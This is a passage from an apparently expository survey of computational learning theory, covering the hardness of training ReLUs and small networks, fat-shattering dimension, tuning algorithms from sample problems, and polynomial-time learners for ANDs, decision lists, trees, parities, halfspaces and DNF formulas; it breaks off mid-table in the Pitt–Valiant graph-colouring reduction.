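Manurangsi and Reichman (2018), in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)*, give a short proof by reduction from set cover. A set cover problem consists of a list of sets and a number k, and asks whether some k of the sets together contain every element. It is a standard NP-hard problem. The reduction gives the ReLU one weight w_S for each set S, plus two extra weights, u and v. With a very small number η, it creates these training points:

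1. For each element, a point on which the weighted sum is u plus the weights of all the sets that contain the element. Its label is 0.
2. For each set S, a point on which the sum is v + w_S, with label η.
3. One point on which the sum is u, with label 1.
4. k + 1 copies of a point on which the sum is v, with label η.

If k sets cover all the elements, let u = 1 and v = η, and give the chosen sets weight −1 and the others weight 0. The sum for each element is then at most 0, so the ReLU outputs 0, which matches the element's label. The ReLU is wrong only at the chosen sets, where it outputs 0 instead of η, so the total squared error is kη².

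Conversely, suppose some weights have total squared error at most kη². Then u must be close to 1, because otherwise the squared error at the third kind of point would far exceed kη². The weight v can't be negative, because the k + 1 copies would then add too much error. For each element, some set that contains it must therefore have a weight negative enough to bring the element's sum down to about 0. For that set, v + w_S is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the error is η². There can be at most k such sets, and together they cover every element.

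*An Approximation Algorithm for training One-Node ReLU Neural Network* (2018) contains an independent proof, which starts from the subset-sum problem.

An efficient proper agnostic learner for ReLUs would solve set cover. We could draw its examples at random from the list above and set ε below the gap between k sets and k + 1. This gap is only polynomially small, so the learner would run in polynomial time, and NP would equal RP. The obstacle is entirely computational, since a pseudo-dimension of at most n + 1 means polynomially many examples are enough.

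Learning is easier when ε is large. If the inputs and weights have length at most 1, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within ε of the best ReLU in time 2^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in n and m. This is polynomial for any fixed ε, but efficient learning requires time polynomial in 1/ε. An earlier improper learner takes only 2^(O(1/ε)) times a polynomial in n, which is still exponential in 1/ε.

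Goel and colleagues proved that, for every fixed k ≥ 2, fitting a sum of k ReLUs to data is NP-hard even when some such sum fits the data perfectly. Earlier work gave a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of this kind when both the number of inputs and the number of units are fixed. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) shows that fixing only the number of inputs isn't enough.

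### The three-node network

Hardness results for small networks go back to the 1980s. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network of three halfspaces, in which two hidden units read n binary inputs and the third unit reads their outputs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights makes this network agree with a given list of on the order of n examples, even though the network's VC dimension is only of order n.

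Their proof uses set splitting, the problem of dividing a collection of elements into two parts so that no set on a given list lies entirely inside one part. Each element becomes a coordinate. The positive examples are the origin and, for each set on the list, the string with 1s at that set's elements. The negative examples are the strings with a single 1. If the output unit computes AND, both hidden units must accept every positive example, and each negative example must be rejected by at least one of them.

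The elements that the first hidden unit rejects form one part, and the rest form the other. If a whole set fell into the first part, each of its elements would lower the first unit's weighted sum from its value at the origin to past the threshold. Together they would lower it even further, so the unit would reject the set's own example, which is positive. The same applies to the second unit, so every solution for the network splits all the sets. Conversely, every valid split gives suitable weights. Six more examples, in three extra dimensions, force the output unit to behave like AND.

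A learner can sometimes avoid this difficulty if it may output other kinds of rule. Blum and Rivest show this for networks whose output unit computes XOR. Training these networks is also NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. However, a single halfspace can fit any data that such a network fits if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs. This is because the XOR of two halfspaces depends only on the sign of the product of two affine functions, and that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. Linear programming can then find the weights.

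### Learning with infinite pseudo-dimension

Low pseudo-dimension isn't necessary for learning either. For example, the class of functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] that never decrease has infinite pseudo-dimension. If the instances are 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and each threshold equals its instance, a function in the class can pass 0.03 above or below each threshold, in any combination, so the class pseudo-shatters all nine instances. The same argument works for 99 evenly spaced instances, with a distance of 0.003 from each threshold, and for arbitrarily many instances with smaller distances.

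These gaps soon become too small to matter to a learner that only has to predict within ε. The fat-shattering dimension excludes them by requiring a margin γ > 0. A class γ-shatters a set of points if each point can be given a fixed threshold so that, for every way of labeling the points "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least γ above the threshold at every point labeled "above" and at least γ below it at every point labeled "below". The fat-shattering dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters, and it can grow as γ shrinks.

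For increasing functions, fat(γ) is at most 1/(2γ), which is ten when γ = 0.05. Suppose the class γ-shatters some instances. For any two neighbours, some function is at least γ above the left threshold at the left instance and at least γ below the right threshold at the right instance. The function does not decrease, so the right threshold is at least 2γ higher than the left one. The lowest threshold is at least γ and the highest is at most 1 − γ, so there are at most 1/(2γ) thresholds.

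The class is also efficiently learnable. To minimize the squared loss, a learner sorts the examples by x and puts each in its own group. Whenever a group has a higher average label than the next group, the learner merges the two. When no such pair remains, it predicts each group's average. Sorting takes order m·log m steps and merging takes order m. The result generalizes because an increasing function, rounded down to multiples of ε, becomes a staircase with at most 1/ε steps on m instances, and there are at most (m + 1)^(1/ε) such staircases. The union bound then gives a sample size of order 1/ε³, up to a logarithmic factor, and the multi-scale argument lowers it to order 1/ε².

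The fat-shattering dimension gives the exact condition for agnostic learning. For functions with a bounded range, as *Logical perspectives on learning statistical objects* (2025) reports from work by Peter Bartlett and Philip Long, a class is agnostically learnable exactly when fat(γ) is finite for every γ. *How hard is learning to cut?* (2025) quotes a lower bound from Anthony and Bartlett's book for functions with values in [0, 1]. For δ below 0.01 and any α between 0 and 1/4, every learner needs at least

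(fat(ε/α) − 1)/(16α)

examples. If fat(γ) is infinite for some γ, no learner can reach an ε below γ/4. The 2025 paper, which studies how to choose cutting planes for integer programs, uses this bound because a large pseudo-dimension alone does not prove that learning needs many examples.

A model with very many weights can also learn from few examples if its fat-shattering dimension is small. Take the functions w·x where w and x both have length at most 1. Their pseudo-dimension equals the number of variables, but fat(γ) is at most 1/γ² for any number of variables. To see why, suppose the class γ-shatters k instances. If we multiply each instance by +1 or −1 and add them up, the sum must have length at least kγ for every choice of signs. But for random signs, the squared length averages at most k. Hence k²γ² ≤ k, so k ≤ 1/γ². For γ = 0.1, the fat-shattering dimension is therefore at most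 100, even with a million variables. For multi-layer networks, Anthony and Bartlett prove similar bounds that depend on the size of the weights and not on their number.

### Regression with exact labels

In the realizable setting, some function in F gives every label exactly, and even infinite fat-shattering dimension need not prevent learning. For example, give each finite set S of natural numbers its own code between 0 and 1, and define

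f_S(x) = 3/4 + code(S)/8 if x is in S, and code(S)/8 otherwise.

These functions shatter every finite set of instances with a margin of 0.3, so fat(0.3) is infinite and no agnostic learner exists. But a learner can identify the function from one exact label, because the label contains the code that identifies S. A little noise in the labels would hide the code, and the learner would then have to find an arbitrary finite set.

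In 2023, Idan Attias and colleagues showed that F is learnable in realizable regression exactly when its one-inclusion-graph dimension is finite at every scale γ. To define this dimension, they consider a learner that sees n instances and all but one of their labels, and must predict the missing one. Each node of the one-inclusion graph is a list of the n values that some function in F gives to the instances, and an edge joins all lists that agree everywhere except at one given instance. The known labels identify an edge, so a learner simply assigns one predicted value to each edge. A list is bad for this learner if the prediction misses its value by more than γ at over a third of the n instances. The dimension at scale γ is the largest n for which we can choose n instances, and a finite part of their graph, so that every learner has at least one bad list in that part.

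In the example with codes, two different functions disagree at every instance. For two or more instances, each edge therefore contains a single list, so the learner can predict the missing value exactly.

### Choosing an algorithm from sample problems

Pseudo-dimension also applies to choosing an algorithm's settings. A delivery company that packs vans every morning could test many packing methods on past loads and keep the best. Gupta and Roughgarden treat this as a learning problem. Each instance is a problem such as one morning's load, and D is the unknown distribution of future problems. Each algorithm corresponds to a function that gives its performance on each problem. If these functions have low pseudo-dimension, the algorithm that does best on a modest number of sample problems will be nearly the best of its family on future ones.

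Their main example is the knapsack problem. Given n items with values v and sizes s, the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limited capacity. A greedy algorithm gives each item the score v/s^ρ and adds items in order of score, skipping any that no longer fit. With ρ = 0 it ranks items by value, and with ρ = 1 by value per unit of size. The best ρ depends on the kind of problems that come up.

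Suppose the capacity is 10 and there are three items. The first has value 12 and size 10, the second has value 7 and size 5, and the third has value 6 and size 5. For small ρ, the algorithm takes only the first item, for a total value of 12. Once ρ exceeds about 0.78, the second item scores higher than the first, and the algorithm takes the second and third for a total value of 13. The total value jumps at that point and is constant on either side of it.

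In general, the ranking can change only where two items have equal scores. Two items of different sizes tie at exactly one value of ρ, and items of equal size never change places. For one problem with n items, the total value is therefore constant on each of at most N = n(n − 1)/2 + 1 intervals of ρ. For m problems together, all the totals are constant on each of at most Nm intervals. Pseudo-shattering m problems requires 2^m different patterns, so 2^m can be at most Nm. With 100 items, N is 4,951 and the inequality holds for m = 16 but not for m = 17, so the pseudo-dimension is at most 16. This bound grows only as log n.

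If we measure each total as a share of the best possible one, the sharper sample-size formula gives about 8,200 sample problems, times a constant, for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. ERM also takes polynomial time, because testing one value of ρ from each interval is enough. An evenly spaced grid of values would be simpler but could miss the best interval, because Gupta and Roughgarden warn that two values of ρ can be arbitrarily close and still lead to completely different selections.

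Maria-Florina Balcan's later work extends the counting argument to many other algorithms by fixing one problem and studying how performance varies with the parameter. Blum and Sharma give her general lemma that if, for every problem, the parameter range splits into at most N intervals on which performance is constant, the family has pseudo-dimension of order log N. Linear contracts, in which an employer pays a worker a fixed share of the revenue, have a similar structure because the worker's best choice of actions changes only at certain critical shares. According to *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), the pseudo-dimension of these contracts is of order log N, where N is the number of critical shares.

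Algorithms with several parameters need a different count. *Generalization Guarantees on Data-Driven Tuning of Gradient Descent with Langevin Updates* (2026) uses a method that goes back to Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum. Suppose a program can decide from h parameters whether the performance on a given problem reaches a given threshold, using only arithmetic and if-statements. Every number it computes is a ratio of polynomials in the parameters. If these ratios have degree at most Δ and the if-statements test at most Λ different ratios, the pseudo-dimension is of order at most h·log(ΔΛ). In gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill on a loss function, each step can multiply the degree, so the degree may grow exponentially with the number of steps, but its logarithm grows only linearly. *Gradient Descent with Provably Tuned Learning-rate Schedules* (2025) applies this method to choosing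 the step sizes, and the 2026 paper applies it to a version of gradient descent that adds random noise at each step.

Some of these results also bound the computing time. *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* (2026) studies algorithms that respond to requests as they arrive, using a predicted price for each of n elements. It shows how to learn good prices in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, from on the order of (β/ε)²(n·log n + log(1/δ)) past request sequences, where β depends on the costs.

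The pseudo-dimension of a family does not show whether its algorithms are fast. Gupta and Roughgarden point out that a family containing only an optimal algorithm for knapsack has minimal pseudo-dimension, though nobody knows an optimal algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The measure is therefore useful mainly for families like the greedy one, where every algorithm is fast and we only need to choose which to use.

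## Classes with polynomial-time learners

An efficient PAC learner requires little more than a fast algorithm for finding a rule that fits the data. Several classes simpler than ReLUs have such an algorithm, but fitting even a single ReLU to data is NP-hard.

A class can be learned in polynomial time if it has a polynomial-time consistent-hypothesis finder and the class H from which the finder takes its rules has polynomially bounded VC dimension. By the VC bound for consistent rules, polynomially many examples are then enough, so the learner draws that many, runs the finder on them and outputs the result. H may contain more rules than the class of possible targets, which helps when the larger class is easier to search. A converse also holds, and hardness proofs for proper learners depend on it.

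### Eliminating literals

For AND-rules the finder is the elimination algorithm, which Valiant already used in 1984. It starts with the AND of all 2n literals, a rule that no instance satisfies. For each positive example, it deletes every literal that is false on that example. It ignores the negative examples. Here it runs on four examples labelled by the target x₁ AND ¬x₄:

| Example (x₁x₂x₃x₄) | Label | Literals left |
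|---|---|---|
| (start) | | x₁, ¬x₁, x₂, ¬x₂, x₃, ¬x₃, x₄, ¬x₄ |
| 1100 | yes | x₁, x₂, ¬x₃, ¬x₄ |
| 0110 | no | x₁, x₂, ¬x₃, ¬x₄ |
| 1110 | yes | x₁, x₂, ¬x₄ |
| 1101 | no | x₁, x₂, ¬x₄ |

The output, x₁ AND x₂ AND ¬x₄, fits all four examples. It accepts the positive ones because the algorithm has deleted every literal they violate. It rejects the negative ones because it contains every literal in the target. Those literals are true on every positive example, so the algorithm never deletes them. The output may also contain extra literals. In this run it contains x₂, so it wrongly rejects 1000 and 1010. If such instances are common, one will soon appear as a positive example, and the algorithm will delete x₂.

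Counting the 3^100 AND-rules over 100 variables gave a sample size of 2,290 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Valiant's analysis counts deletions instead. He proves that if each trial succeeds with probability at least 1/h, regardless of earlier outcomes, then 2h(S + ln h) trials produce at least S successes with probability above 1 − 1/h. In elimination, each positive example is a trial, and it succeeds if it deletes at least one literal. As long as the current rule rejects more than a fraction 1/h of positive examples, the next one has at least that chance of deleting something. At most n + 1 examples can delete anything, since the first removes n literals and each later one removes at least one of the n that remain, so S = n + 1. For n = 100 and h = 20, about 4,160 positive examples are enough to leave a rule that rejects at most 5% of them, with probability above 95%.

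OR-rules can be learned the same way with the labels exchanged. The learner starts with the OR of all literals and, for each negative example, deletes the literals that are true on it.

### Short clauses as new variables

A k-CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most k literals. A 2-CNF spam rule might be "(contains 'prize' OR contains 'winner') AND (unknown sender OR contains a link)". We can learn such a rule by feature expansion, which treats every possible clause of at most k literals as a new variable whose value we can compute from the original instance. The target is then an AND of new variables, so elimination finds a rule that fits.

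The new variables depend heavily on one another. For example, if "x₁ OR x₂" is false, then "x₁ OR x₃" has the same value as x₃. With 100 original variables and k = 3, there are 1,313,600 clauses, but at most 2^100 of the 2^1,313,600 ways to set them can occur. The elimination algorithm still works because it learns ANDs under every distribution, including this one over clause values. A learner that needed independent variables would have no guarantee here.

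The drawback is the number of clauses, which is at most about (2n)^k. For n = 100 and k = 3, there are 2^1,313,600 possible ANDs of the new variables, so the counting bound requires about 18 million examples at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Checking every clause on every example then takes up to 2.4·10^13 steps, which is manageable for a large computer. For k = 5, the same calculation gives about 8·10^19 steps. The running time is n^O(k), which is polynomial for any fixed k but grows quickly with k.

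No learner can avoid this growth for k-CNF. k-CNF formulas are the negations of k-DNF formulas, so the two classes have the same VC dimension. 3-DNF formulas on 100 bits shatter a set of 161,700 strings, so a learner for 3-CNF on 100 bits needs at least 100,000 examples at ε = 0.05.

The method also learns a class for which so many examples are not necessary. A k-term DNF formula is an OR of at most k terms of any length. By the distributive law, (a AND b) OR (c AND d) equals

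(a OR c) AND (a OR d) AND (b OR c) AND (b OR d),

and in general a k-term DNF becomes a k-CNF whose clauses take one literal from each term. The learner can therefore output a k-CNF formula, which matters because finding a fitting 3-term DNF formula is NP-hard. There are at most 3^300 DNF formulas with three terms on 100 variables, so about 6,700 examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time, against 18 million for this one. As Servedio remarks, an algorithm that takes time polynomial in both n and k is conceivable, but for constant k nobody has improved on n^O(k) in four decades.

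### Decision lists

A decision list is a chain of if-then-else rules, each of which tests one literal. For example:

if the sender is in the address book, then wanted; else if the email contains "prize", then spam; else if it addresses the user by name, then wanted; else spam.

Neither an AND nor an OR can express this rule. Ronald Rivest introduced the class in 1987 with a greedy algorithm that finds a list fitting the data:

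1. Look for a literal that is true on at least one remaining example, and for which all the remaining examples that make it true have the same label.
2. Add the rule "if this literal, then that label" to the end of the list, and remove the examples it covers.
3. Repeat until all remaining examples have the same label, which becomes the default.

Suppose the sample has five emails, each described by three bits that record, in order, whether the sender is in the address book, whether "prize" appears and whether the user's name appears. The emails are 110 (wanted), 100 (wanted), 011 (spam), 001 (wanted) and 000 (spam). The algorithm can test for a known sender first, because both emails from known senders are wanted. It can't start with "prize", because one email containing it is wanted and another is spam. Once the emails from known senders are removed, the only email left with "prize" is spam,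 so "prize" can come second. The user's name then separates the last two emails.

The algorithm might choose different rules from the target's, but it can always find another rule while examples remain. Let r be the first rule in the target list whose literal is true on some remaining example. No earlier rule in the target covers any remaining example, so r labels every remaining example on which its literal is true. These examples all have the same label, so the algorithm can use that literal. Each literal appears in the output at most once, so there are at most 2n rounds, and in each round the algorithm checks at most 2n literals against m examples.

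Decision lists over n variables have VC dimension n + 1. They shatter the set containing the all-0 string and the n strings with a single 1, because a list can have a separate rule for each variable and leave the all-0 string to the default. They can't shatter a larger set because every decision list is a halfspace, and halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. A list's output is the sign of a weighted sum over the rules whose literals are true, where "yes" counts as +1, "no" counts as −1, and each rule has half the weight of the one before it. The sign is correct because the first true rule outweighs all the later ones together.

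In a k-decision list, each test may be an AND of up to k literals. With feature expansion, Rivest's algorithm learns this class in time n^O(k). The class includes every k-DNF formula, since a list can output yes when any term is true and no by default. It also includes every k-CNF formula, since a list can output no when all the literals in some clause are false and yes by default.

### Decision trees

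A decision tree tests one variable at each internal node, follows the branch that matches the variable's value, and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. Its size s is the number of leaves. In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler showed how to learn these trees in time n^O(log s), using a quantity called rank. A leaf has rank 0. An internal node's rank is the larger of its two subtrees' ranks, or one more than their shared rank if they are equal. A tree of rank r contains a complete binary tree with 2^r leaves, so a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

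Their algorithm finds a rank-r tree consistent with m examples in order m·(n + 1)^(2r) steps. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes it as a backtracking search through all trees of small rank, and notes that it works for arbitrary distributions. Avrim Blum later found a shorter argument, which converts the tree into a decision list. Every internal node has at least one child of lower rank, so some leaf of a rank-r tree is at most r steps from the root. The tests on the path to that leaf form an AND of at most r literals. We make "if this AND holds, output the leaf's label" the first rule of the list, remove the leaf by putting its sibling in their parent's place, and repeat to get the next rule. Removing a leaf this way never raises the rank, so the result is an r-decision list, which Rivest's algorithm can learn.

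A running time of n^O(log s) is called quasi-polynomial. When s is polynomial in n, it grows more slowly than 2^(n^c) for any c > 0, but faster than any fixed power of n. A tree with 64 leaves on 100 variables becomes a 6-decision list, which leaves about 79 billion ANDs of up to six literals to consider. But there are fewer than 2^609 such trees, so about 8,500 examples would be enough to learn the tree at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 if computation time were ignored.

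Part of the difficulty is finding the relevant variables. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of the n variables, so a decision tree with 2^k leaves can represent it. The obvious learner tries sets of k variables until it finds one where all examples that agree on those variables have the same label. It then outputs a table of the observed labels. For n = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million sets to try. According to Servedio, no algorithm for arbitrary distributions improves on this n^O(k) search.

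### Parities

A parity function outputs the XOR of some subset of the variables, so it outputs 1 when an odd number of the variables in that subset are 1. Greedy methods fail on this class because no single test does better than guessing. If the instances are uniformly random, any function that ignores even one variable in the subset agrees with the parity exactly half the time.

Linear algebra works instead. Let s_i be 1 if variable i belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Each example is then an equation in the unknowns s_i, with arithmetic modulo 2. Suppose n = 4 and the sample contains 1100 (yes), 0111 (no), 1010 (no) and 0011 (yes). The equations are

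s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0, s₁ + s₃ = 0, s₃ + s₄ = 1.

Adding the second and fourth equations gives s₂ = 1. The first then gives s₁ = 0, the third s₃ = 0 and the fourth s₄ = 1, so the function is x₂ XOR x₄. In general, Gaussian elimination finds a solution in polynomial time, and if there are several, any of them works. There are 2^n parities, so for n = 100 about 1,480 examples are enough at the usual ε and δ. The method needs every label to be correct, because one wrong label can change the whole solution. Learning parities from noisy labels seems far harder.

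Feature expansion also works here. Adding a variable for each AND of up to k variables lets the same algorithm learn polynomials of degree k modulo 2 in time n^O(k).

A related method learns rules that require several XORs to be 0 at once. The XOR of two positive examples of such a rule also satisfies the rule, so the learner accepts exactly the strings it can build by XORing positive examples together, which it can test by Gaussian elimination. All of these strings satisfy the target rule, so none of them is a negative example. The elimination algorithm for ANDs also outputs the smallest rule in its class that contains all the positive examples.

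### Halfspaces by linear programming

For a halfspace, the unknowns are its weights w₁, …, w_n and a constant w₀. In Servedio's example with three inputs, a positive example at (−2.2, 1.4, 6) becomes the inequality

w₀ − 2.2w₁ + 1.4w₂ + 6w₃ ≥ 0.

A negative example requires the sum to be below 0. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the rule, so we can require the sum to be at most −1 instead. Finding weights that satisfy all these inequalities is a linear programming problem, which known algorithms solve in polynomial time. Halfspaces have VC dimension n + 1, so this method is a polynomial-time PAC learner.

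The running time of the known algorithms is polynomial in n, m and the number of digits in the data, but a single real coordinate can have infinitely many digits. Even a computer that did exact arithmetic on real numbers in one step would need a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one for which the number of arithmetic operations depends only on n and m. In his November 2025 survey, Servedio called the existence of such an algorithm for linear programming a famous open question. In practice, one rounds the data and counts its digits as part of the input size.

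The problem disappears when instances are bit strings. Every halfspace on n bits can be written with integer weights whose absolute values sum to at most 2^O(n log n), so the weights take only polynomially many digits to write down. Johan Håstad showed that some halfspaces require weights this large.

### Polynomial threshold functions

Feature expansion is much more powerful when combined with linear programming. A polynomial threshold function of degree d outputs 1 when a polynomial p(x) of degree at most d is at least 0. If each product of up to d inputs becomes a new variable, p is a weighted sum of these variables, and the function is a halfspace in them. For fixed d, n inputs give on the order of n^d products, so the VC dimension and the number of unknowns in the linear program are at most of this order, and the learner runs in time n^O(d). With 100 input bits and d = 3, the linear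 program has 166,751 unknowns.

No halfspace computes the XOR of two bits, but the degree-2 polynomial x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 1/2 is positive exactly when one bit is 1 and the other is 0. To learn a class this way, it is enough to prove that every function in it has a polynomial threshold function of low degree.

Several of the results above also follow from writing functions as thresholds of low-degree polynomials. A k-DNF formula is true exactly when the sum of its terms is at least 1/2, and each term is a product of at most k factors of the form x_i or 1 − x_i. A k-decision list has a threshold representation of degree k by the halving-weights argument, and the result for decision trees follows by converting them to lists. This method does not give an efficient learner for parities, because Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in the 1960s that the XOR of n bits requires degree n.

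For other classes, no other known method is as fast as this one. Troy Lee showed that every formula of AND, OR and NOT gates with s leaves has a polynomial threshold function of degree O(√s), which gives a learner with running time n^O(√s). The proof builds on fast quantum algorithms for evaluating formulas, but the learner itself is classical. The learner is faster than memorizing all 2^n labels only when s is well below n².

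Results for ANDs of several halfspaces depend on their weight W, the sum of the absolute values of the integer weights. Adam Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Servedio found polynomials of degree order k·log k·log W for the AND of k halfspaces, and of order √W·log k, which is better when W is small and k is large. For two halfspaces of weight n, the running time is therefore n^O(log n). Alexander Sherstov proved that these require degree of order log n, and that two halfspaces with unrestricted weights can require degree of order n, which makes the method useless. A different method now covers the unrestricted case when instances are made of bits. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (Chen, Fatehpuria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 algorithm that learns any function of roughly log n halfspaces in time 2^Õ(√n), where the tilde hides powers of log n.

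### DNF formulas with many terms

Valiant asked for a polynomial-time learner for DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, and nobody has found one. An s-leaf decision tree is an s-term DNF formula with a term for each yes leaf, but a short DNF formula may have no small tree, so the problem is at least as hard as learning trees. Nader Bshouty gave the first nontrivial algorithm in 1996, with √n in the exponent. In 2004, Klivans and Servedio reduced this to a cube root by showing that every s-term DNF formula on n variables has a polynomial threshold function of degree order n^(1/3)·log s. The learner's running time is then

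2^Õ(n^(1/3)·log s).

Their construction treats long and short terms differently. Choose a length t, and call a term long if it has more than t literals.

1. Remove the long terms with a decision tree. There are only 2n literals, so some literal appears in at least a fraction t/(2n) of the long terms. The tree tests this literal. If it is false, all those terms are false and drop out. After about (2n/t)·ln s such answers on any path, no long terms are left. If the literal is true, no long terms need drop out, but this branch doesn't raise the bound on the rank. The tree has rank at most about (2n/t)·ln s, and each leaf holds a DNF formula with short terms only.
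2. Find a polynomial for each leaf. For each term, take the fraction of its literals that are true. This is 1 if the term is true and at most 1 − 1/t if it is false. A polynomial of degree about √t, applied to this fraction, gives at least 2 for a true term and a value between −1 and 1 for a false one. Raising it to an even power of at least log₂(2s) gives at least 2s for a true term and at most 1 for a false one. The sum over all s terms exceeds s exactly when some term is true.
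3. Combine the leaves. As with decision lists, widely spaced weights ensure that the first rule to apply decides the sign. The degree is the rank from step 1 plus the degree from step 2.

The polynomial in step 2 is a Chebyshev polynomial, which stays between −1 and 1 on an interval and, outside it, grows as fast as any polynomial of the same degree with that bound can. For terms with 100 literals, degree 10 is enough to separate true terms from false ones by a factor of two, while raising the fraction of satisfied literals to a power would take degree 69.

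The total degree is of order (n/t + √t)·log s. A larger t makes the tree simpler but the polynomials at its leaves more complicated. The two terms are equal at t = n^(2/3), which gives a total degree of order n^(1/3)·log s.

### Why the method stops at the cube root

A better choice of polynomial can't improve the exponent, because Minsky and Papert had already found a DNF formula that requires a polynomial of degree of order n^(1/3). The formula has m blocks of 4m² variables each, so n = 4m³, and it is true when some block is all 1s. Suppose a polynomial p of degree d has the right sign on every instance.

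1. Average p over all ways of rearranging the variables within each block. Rearranging never changes the right answer, so the average still has the right sign. It depends only on the number of 0s in each block, z₁, …, z_m, and is a polynomial in these numbers of degree at most d.
2. Set z_i = (u − (2i − 1))² and let u take the values 0, 1, …, 2m. Each z_i is then a whole number no larger than 4m², so these are possible counts.
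3. When u is odd, one of the z_i is 0 and the answer is yes. When u is even, none is 0 and the answer is no. The result is a polynomial in u of degree at most 2d that changes sign 2m times, so d is at least m.

With ten blocks of 400 variables, for example, n is 4,000 and the degree must be at least 10. This bound applies only to learners that rely on low-degree polynomials in the original variables, so it doesn't prove that DNF formulas are hard to learn. A faster learner would need a different method.

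No such idea appears in the results published since Servedio's survey. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues still quoted a running time of 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) for DNF formulas of polynomial size. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, compared the release to three decades of progress in theoretical computer science. His selection from it, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), contains no learner for DNF formulas or decision trees. The nearest entry concerns how often flipping one input bit changes the output of a polynomial threshold function. In November, Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, still gave n^O(log s) as the best known time for decision trees, and proved that under a cryptographic assumption no algorithm can be much faster.

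### One layer deeper

A DNF formula is a circuit with two layers of gates, ANDs and then an OR. For polynomial-size circuits with three layers of ANDs and ORs, no known learner runs in time 2^o(n) on arbitrary distributions. The polynomial method needs at least about 2^√n time, because some of these circuits require polynomials of degree almost √n, and nobody has shown that it runs in time close to that. Researchers have therefore tried to beat the 2^n steps that plain memorization takes.

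Chen and colleagues learn three-layer circuits of size n^γ in time 2^(n − cn), where c is of order 1/γ. The previous record saved only a factor of 2^(n/O(log n)). Their algorithm picks a random set of variables and runs a separate learner for each way of fixing all the others. Fixing variables usually simplifies the circuit enough that a halfspace over suitable new features can represent it, and the Perceptron, a classic algorithm for learning halfspaces, can then find one. For the few settings where this fails, the algorithm memorizes labels. The analysis needs better polynomial approximations of CNF formulas than were previously available. These again come from Chebyshev polynomials, which speed up a random walk that searches for a violated clause. Anthropic's Fable 5 model proposed the main ideas. The result holds even in the mistake-bound model, which is at least as hard as PAC learning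 and requires the learner to predict labels one by one on instances in any order.

### Running times compared

The table leaves out the dependence on ε and δ, which is polynomial throughout. The exponents k and d count as constants in the VC dimension column.

| Class on n bits | VC dimension | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND-rules | n | elimination | polynomial |
| k-CNF | order n^k | elimination over clauses | n^O(k) |
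| k-term DNF | at most 1.6kn | elimination over clauses, output in k-CNF | n^O(k) |
| Decision lists | n + 1 | Rivest's greedy algorithm | polynomial |
| k-decision lists | order n^k | greedy algorithm over ANDs | n^O(k) |
| Parities | n | Gaussian elimination | polynomial |
| Halfspaces | n + 1 | linear programming | polynomial |
| Degree-d polynomial threshold functions | order n^d | linear programming over products | n^O(d) |
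| Decision trees with s leaves | at most order s·log n | conversion to log₂(s)-decision lists | n^O(log s) |
| Formulas with s leaves | at most order s·log n | polynomial threshold functions | n^O(√s) |
| s-term DNF | at most 1.6sn | polynomial threshold functions | 2^Õ(n^(1/3)·log s) |

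## When finding a rule that fits the data is NP-hard

The polynomial-time learner for 3-term DNF formulas returns a 3-CNF formula, which can have thousands of clauses though the target has only three terms. A three-term formula would be easier to read, but Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988) that no efficient learner can always find one unless RP = NP. They showed that anyone with an efficient proper learner could use it to find a 3-term DNF formula that fits a given list of examples, and that this task is NP-hard.

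### From a proper learner to a consistent rule

Suppose we have m distinct instances with labels, and want to know whether some rule in a class C fits all of them. A proper PAC learner for C expects random draws from a distribution, so we make one out of the list:

1. Let D give each of the m examples probability 1/m, and set ε = 1/(2m) and δ = 1/2.
2. Run the learner. Each time it requests an example, pick one from the list at random. Stop the learner if it exceeds its guaranteed running time.
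3. Check the output on all m examples. Answer yes if it fits them all, and no otherwise.

If some rule in C fits the list, the learner gets the same examples as if that rule were the target. With probability at least 1/2, its output then has error at most 1/(2m). A single mistake on the list would mean an error of at least 1/m, so an output with error this low makes none. If no rule in C fits the list, the output always fails the check, because a proper learner only outputs rules from C.

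The procedure therefore never wrongly answers yes, and it finds a fitting rule with probability at least 1/2 if one exists. It runs in polynomial time because 1/ε is 2m, so the fitting problem is in RP. If the problem is also NP-complete, then RP = NP.

Nobody can currently prove these hardness results without assuming that RP ≠ NP. Pitt and Valiant point out that if P = NP, a learner can draw enough examples and use a fast algorithm for NP problems to find a rule that fits them. This works for nearly any class whose rules are short and easy to evaluate. An unconditional proof that 3-term DNF formulas have no efficient proper learner would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

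The argument requires ε below 1/m, so it does not rule out a proper learner that only achieves 5% error. Boosting does not extend the argument to such a learner. It would reduce the error to 1/(2m), but it outputs a vote among many rules, which is usually not in C.

### Colouring a graph with three terms

A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. 3-colouring is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether we can give each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Pitt and Valiant turn a graph with n vertices into labelled strings of n bits. Each vertex becomes a positive example with a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere. Each edge becomes a negative example with 0s in the positions of its two endpoints and 1s elsewhere.

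Take four vertices and every edge except {1,4}. The reduction produces nine examples:

| Comes from | Instance (x₁x₂x₃x₄) | Label |
|---|---|---|
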